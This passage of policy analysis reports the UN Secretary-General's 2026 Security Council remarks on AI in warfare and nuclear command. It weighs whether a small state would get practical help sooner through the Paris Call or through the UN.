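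The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that AI was shaping decisions in war and that armed groups as well as states could obtain these capabilities. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe". He covered all the dangers at the top of the three rankings, but did not say which one governments should deal with first.

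A small state with one diplomat for AI would probably get practical help sooner from the Paris Call, if the signers build the repository. The state could then use test results without waiting for every country to agree on a framework. The UN will be slower, but the United States and China both belong to it, and any agreement on nuclear command will need their support.
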